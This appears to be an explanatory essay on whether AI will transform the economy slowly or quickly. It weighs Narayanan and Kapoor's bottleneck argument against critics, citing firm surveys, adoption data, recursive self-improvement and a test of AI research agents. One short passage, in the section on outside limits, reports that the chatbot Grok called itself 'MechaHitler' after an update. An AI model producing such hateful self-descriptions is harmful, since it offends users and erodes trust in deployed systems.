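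The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI can eventually do everything a person can. If it can, it could also do the new jobs, including managing other AI systems. Companies could pay people to record themselves doing any remaining task, then use the recordings to train a model.

Recording and training take time, and some firms would refuse to share the data. But the objection does show a gap in the argument about receding AGI. New tasks protect human work only while people learn them sooner or do them better than machines. An AI that learned new jobs as quickly as people do could keep up as the tasks changed.

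In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan agreed that AGI is already here in the sense that existing models could transform the economy over a couple of decades, even if they never improved, as people gradually dealt with the barriers to using them. Cowen reached a similar position when he called o3 AGI without raising his growth estimate.

### Bottlenecks as things to reform

In his keynote in Seoul on 9 July 2026, Narayanan also softened the claim that capability progress doesn't matter. He called the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through recursive self-improvement. The original essay made no such exception for faster progress in methods. He still maintained that nothing a company achieved in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

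By autumn the argument had a large audience outside AI research. Narayanan was the guest on *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show released on 9 October. Its title matches a distinction in the essay, where power means the ability to change one's surroundings, which intelligence alone doesn't provide.

On 10 November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a non-profit called the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL) in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They reject the idea that superintelligence will remove every bottleneck, but they also criticise people who treat present institutions as fixed, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are already safer than human drivers.

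Cowen treats the time needed for drug trials as a bottleneck and a reason to expect slow growth. But Kapoor and colleagues start from this bottleneck and ask whether computer simulations could replace some testing, or whether regulators could reorganise the approval process.

If such reforms succeed, AI could change the economy sooner than the history of electricity suggests, even without better models. Narayanan and Kapoor had already called their view "as much a prescription as a prediction" in 2025. Their forecast that AI will take decades to spread therefore depends partly on how well governments and firms follow their advice.

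## How fast AI is spreading, and whether it can remove its own bottlenecks

In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cited both figures from the same study and put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. That range implies that people got about 25% more done in the hours they used AI. The total gain was small mainly because they used it for so few hours.

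### Users and hours of use

ChatGPT's user growth slowed after its first two months, but the slowdown was temporary. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in about two months but had reached only 200 million a year later. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026).

Narayanan and Kapoor think these counts mostly measure deployment. They would judge diffusion by how long people use AI and what they use it for. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began switching between models automatically. Low use was therefore partly due to which model ChatGPT picked by default, a barrier that could be removed much faster than people's habits change.

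Estimates of how many doctors use AI depend heavily on the survey question. The American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but its definition included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Scott Alexander is a doctor who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly becomes superintelligent. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), he cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The surveys probably asked different questions of different groups of doctors.

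Alexander thinks AI may be the fastest-spreading technology ever. The 2024 study supports him on the number of users, since 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the comparison ignores hours of use and the high price of early computers. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique from May 2026, argues that the study instead understates AI's spread, because a survey of adults misses the AI that firms build into their own software. It also compares AI with smartphones, search engines and social media, which took off in years rather than decades.

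AI has reached people faster than the computer did, as the critics say. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that its low price explains much of this, but the low price is itself an advantage over earlier technologies. An office can try AI without buying a machine for every desk.

AI also has to change what people do once they have it. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) called AI "still a rounding error in everyday life". He attributes this partly to AI having given most people few tangible new goods.

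### Effects that firms report

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They used stratified samples, drawing firms separately from different groups so that the mix resembled the wider economy. According to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, research teams at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, Macquarie University and two central banks asked identical questions between November 2025 and January 2026.

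Yotzov and colleagues found that about 69% of the firms used AI, with higher rates among younger and more productive firms. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly, and a quarter didn't use it at all. Average use was only 1.5 hours a week, or just under 4% of a 40-hour week. That is slightly above the top of the 2024 range for American working hours, but executives aren't typical workers, so the two figures can't show a trend.

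People Matters reports that in the March 2026 revision of the study, more than 90% of firms saw no measurable effect from AI on employment over the previous three years, and 89% saw none on labour productivity. The February version put the share of firms with no effect on either at "over 80%".

Executives would struggle to notice a 1% change in productivity, let alone trace it to AI, so their answers don't rule out small gains. The survey also ended in January 2026, before most of that year's improvements in AI agents. It is good evidence that AI had not transformed the typical firm by then, but it does little to show whether the total effect was zero or half a per cent.

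The same executives expected more from AI over the next three years, according to Yotzov and colleagues. On average, they predicted that it would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. That productivity gain is just under half a percentage point a year, very close to Cowen's estimate. The output forecast is lower because the executives plan to employ fewer people. If those people found equally productive work elsewhere, output across the economy would rise by more than 0.8%. Employees instead expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

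A survey of 734 American executives found larger gains. On average, they reported that AI raised labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025, and they expected a gain of 3.0% in 2026, according to the *AI Survey Appendix*. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) nonetheless describe adoption as "widespread but shallow", with most firms mainly paying for subscriptions.

The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. If nine firms in ten gained nothing and the tenth gained 18%, the average gain would be 1.8%. The American sample may also lean towards firms interested in AI, since some of it came from business associations and Duke University alumni. But a few big winners would matter for the forecast, because a small number of firms can learn to use AI well long before the typical firm does, and then grow at its expense.

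### Software as the fast case

Programmers have changed how they work faster than almost anyone, in a few years rather than decades. Alexander cited a survey in which 62% of programmers already used AI for coding. By September 2026, Narayanan was writing that many companies and teams had basically reached the point where AI wrote all of their code.

Narayanan says the results have been modest. Teams release software moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), he and Kapoor argue that even in fields with few regulations, AI does not cause mass layoffs simply by becoming capable enough. Some companies have blamed AI for their layoffs, but Narayanan said in his July keynote that in every case he and Kapoor examined, the company was under financial pressure and AI was a convenient explanation.

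The evidence from software therefore supports each side on a different point. Early adoption can happen in a few years when a tool works well and nobody has to approve it. But writing code faster hasn't made the rest of a software company much faster. Programmers face unusually few outside barriers, so most professions will probably take longer. "Moderately faster" is Narayanan's own impression, and he has a stake in the answer.

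Alexander suggests judging AI by how much users will pay for it, which he says is growing at a historically fast rate. Curiosity alone is hard to accept as an explanation for this spending, but the spending reflects what customers hope to gain as well as what they have gained.

### The case that AI can get round the bottlenecks

Even if AI has changed firms slowly so far, more capable AI might not require firms to change as much. A hospital that wanted a sepsis prediction tool in the 2010s had to hold meetings, pay for the software, connect it to its records and train its doctors, whereas a doctor who wants ChatGPT's feedback on a treatment plan can type the plan in. Alexander argues that AI is easy to fit into existing work because it resembles a person in some ways, so a lawyer can consult it much as they would a paralegal.

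A system that could do whole jobs would take this further. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sets out the argument that AI might adapt itself to the job, whereas earlier technologies forced firms to adapt the job to the machine. If older firms still moved slowly, start-ups could build themselves around AI and take their customers, as Uber took customers from taxi companies while disregarding taxi laws. A start-up has no old departments to reorganise, so it is like a factory owner in 1920 who could build on an empty field.

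How much this helps the economy depends on how fast the new firms grow. Suppose firms built around AI produce twice as much per worker as their rivals. If they take on an extra 1% of an industry's workers each year, they add about one percentage point to its annual productivity growth, or about five points at first if they take on an extra 5%. Even the 1% rate would exceed Cowen's estimate if it happened across the whole economy.

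Alexander also thinks Narayanan and Kapoor study the wrong adopters. They look at cautious institutions such as hospitals and courts, while he expects the most aggressive users to set the pace. He considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the most important adopters. He cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. AI companies face little regulation and can use their own models to develop better ones. He expects the resulting superintelligence to help with other bottlenecks, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

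The focus on aggressive adopters makes more sense for AI capabilities than for economic growth. A few AI companies could speed up AI research for everyone, but they can't raise the productivity of hospitals that don't use their products. Growth depends on how much of the economy changes, so large, cautious sectors still matter.

Alexander's final argument is about why self-driving cars learned so slowly. Some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours, so he thinks the delay came from software that needed far more data than a person does. If future AI learns from as little experience as people do, most of that delay disappears. He sees no reason why AI couldn't eventually need even less.

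### Limits outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so improving the system doesn't remove them. Even a new drug company built around AI would have to run clinical trials, which Narayanan says can involve thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years, unless the regulator accepts an earlier sign of success.

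Legal liability also remains a bottleneck, because improving a model reduces its mistakes but doesn't determine who pays for them. *Lab vs. Life* notes that customers' preferences and firms' fear of public backlash can also slow adoption, even where no law forbids it.

Some outside limits are weaker than others. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an update, and its owner briefly took it offline. Alexander points out that millions of people soon went back to asking it factual questions. Consumers may therefore forgive bad failures when little is at stake for them, though a hospital's insurer is unlikely to.

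The two sides are partly talking about different delays. Better AI could plausibly connect itself to a company's old software, but it can't make a five-year trial finish in one year. The important question for growth is how much of the economy depends on delays of the second kind, and neither side has measured it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about almost everything else, but concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

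### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In 2025 Alexander expected it to begin within two to ten years, and it is the main reason he thinks present limits will stop mattering. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides this outlook into three claims: AI will automate most AI research within a few years, the loop will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt all three, but their economic forecast depends only on the last one being wrong.

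Narayanan changed his position when he made an exception for recursive self-improvement in his July 2026 keynote. In September 2025, he and Kapoor had argued that the outside limits would hold even if AI could improve itself recursively, and conceded in a footnote that they might be wrong. If self-improvement changed AI's eventual effects without immediately removing the delays, he could still consistently deny that it would suddenly put people out of work, but his newer position is clearly more cautious.

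He also thinks people use the term for very different things. At one extreme, a model tries many small changes to its own design and keeps whatever scores better, which resembles automated methods that researchers have used for years. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve AI. Narayanan thinks the first kind could soon make models much faster and more efficient, because a computer can check the results.

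How much such gains would speed up AI research overall depends on how much of the work stays at its current speed. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing similar to Jones's weak links. If agents did 70% of AI research a hundred times as fast and the rest stayed the same, research overall would go about 3.3 times as fast, enough to fit more than three years of progress into one. If they sped up 95% of it that much, the overall speedup would be about 17 times.

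In the most extreme scenarios, AI capability approaches infinity at a fixed date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this can happen only if the time needed to produce each generation of AI falls rapidly towards zero. For example, if the first generation took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into two years. If no generation could take less than a month, at most 24 would fit. Progress at that pace would still be extraordinarily fast, and growth can be faster than exponential without approaching infinity at a fixed date.

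### A test of open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), including Narayanan, tested AI agents on research that a computer can't easily score. They gave the agents the main questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model relies on. The original authors knew the problems well enough to judge the results in detail.

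Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate funds for experiments. It could search the web, run experiments and send its drafts to AI reviewers. The original authors then graded the two finished papers on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), giving one a 2 and the other a 1.

The agents handled all the engineering. They fixed faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that they would get stuck in errors. Their first ideas were good and resembled the original authors' ideas, but they gave up on them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five.

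AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. The team repeated one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own software. It spent the whole sum in just over two days, but its paper had most of the same problems.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known to doubt that runaway self-improvement is near. They published the reviews and most of the records so others could check their judgement. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had limited its ability to do advanced AI research.

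The test is good evidence that the agents of mid-2026 could not run a research project on their own, but much weaker evidence of how long that will remain true. AI's proofs of famous theorems are hard to explain without some ability to find new approaches, although a computer can check a proof but not whether a research question is worth asking. In September 2026 Narayanan accepted that the weaknesses in creativity and judgement might soon disappear.

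He now puts more weight on a problem also seen in human science, where individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. He worries that AI will make this worse, because researchers who use similar models will have similar ideas. That may be true of science in general, but AI capabilities have risen quickly while AI researchers were adopting these tools, so any slowdown in their field isn't visible yet. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the research tests regularly with better models.

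### What would change Narayanan's mind

In an April 2025 debate with Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Narayanan named several things that would change his view. The magazine *Asterisk* published the debate as *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Cotra asked about a general assistant that arrived in 2025 or 2026, worked out of the box, and could send emails and book flights well enough that people would want to use it. Narayanan said this would be "a big shift" and that he would want to understand how so many barriers had fallen so quickly.

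By mid-2026 agents could do the individual steps. In the research test they submitted drafts to review websites through a browser and collected the replies from their own email accounts. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, an agent built and published an iPhone app. But the research agents were less dependable than an assistant with a credit card would have to be. They forgot instructions as the days passed, and one saved an access token, which works like a password, in its project files.

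Narayanan also said he would find a reliable agent "super convincing" even if it were too slow and expensive to sell. Nothing in the research test suggests that money alone would produce one, since two agents left most of their budget unused and the one that spent it all did little better. Cotra suggested that reliability might instead improve all at once, when AI learns to notice and correct its own mistakes. The agents in the test could notice their mistakes, through their reviewers, but didn't know how to fix them.

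Cotra also gave the example of AI companies letting their systems lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money, and Narayanan said this would substantially change his views. In September 2026 he noted that Anthropic's own chart of automation still showed the highest level, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, at 0%. Cotra worried that companies would concentrate on automating AI research and neglect ordinary products, so that the rest of the economy would change little until very capable systems arrived. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he expects AI to need a lot of practice in real workplaces.

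Evidence from mid-2026 suggests that the first condition was partly met and the other two were not. Narayanan said in his July keynote that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision, and handling high-stakes tasks. By that rule, a general-purpose agent can already book flights without supervision, as long as a wrong booking is cheap to fix.
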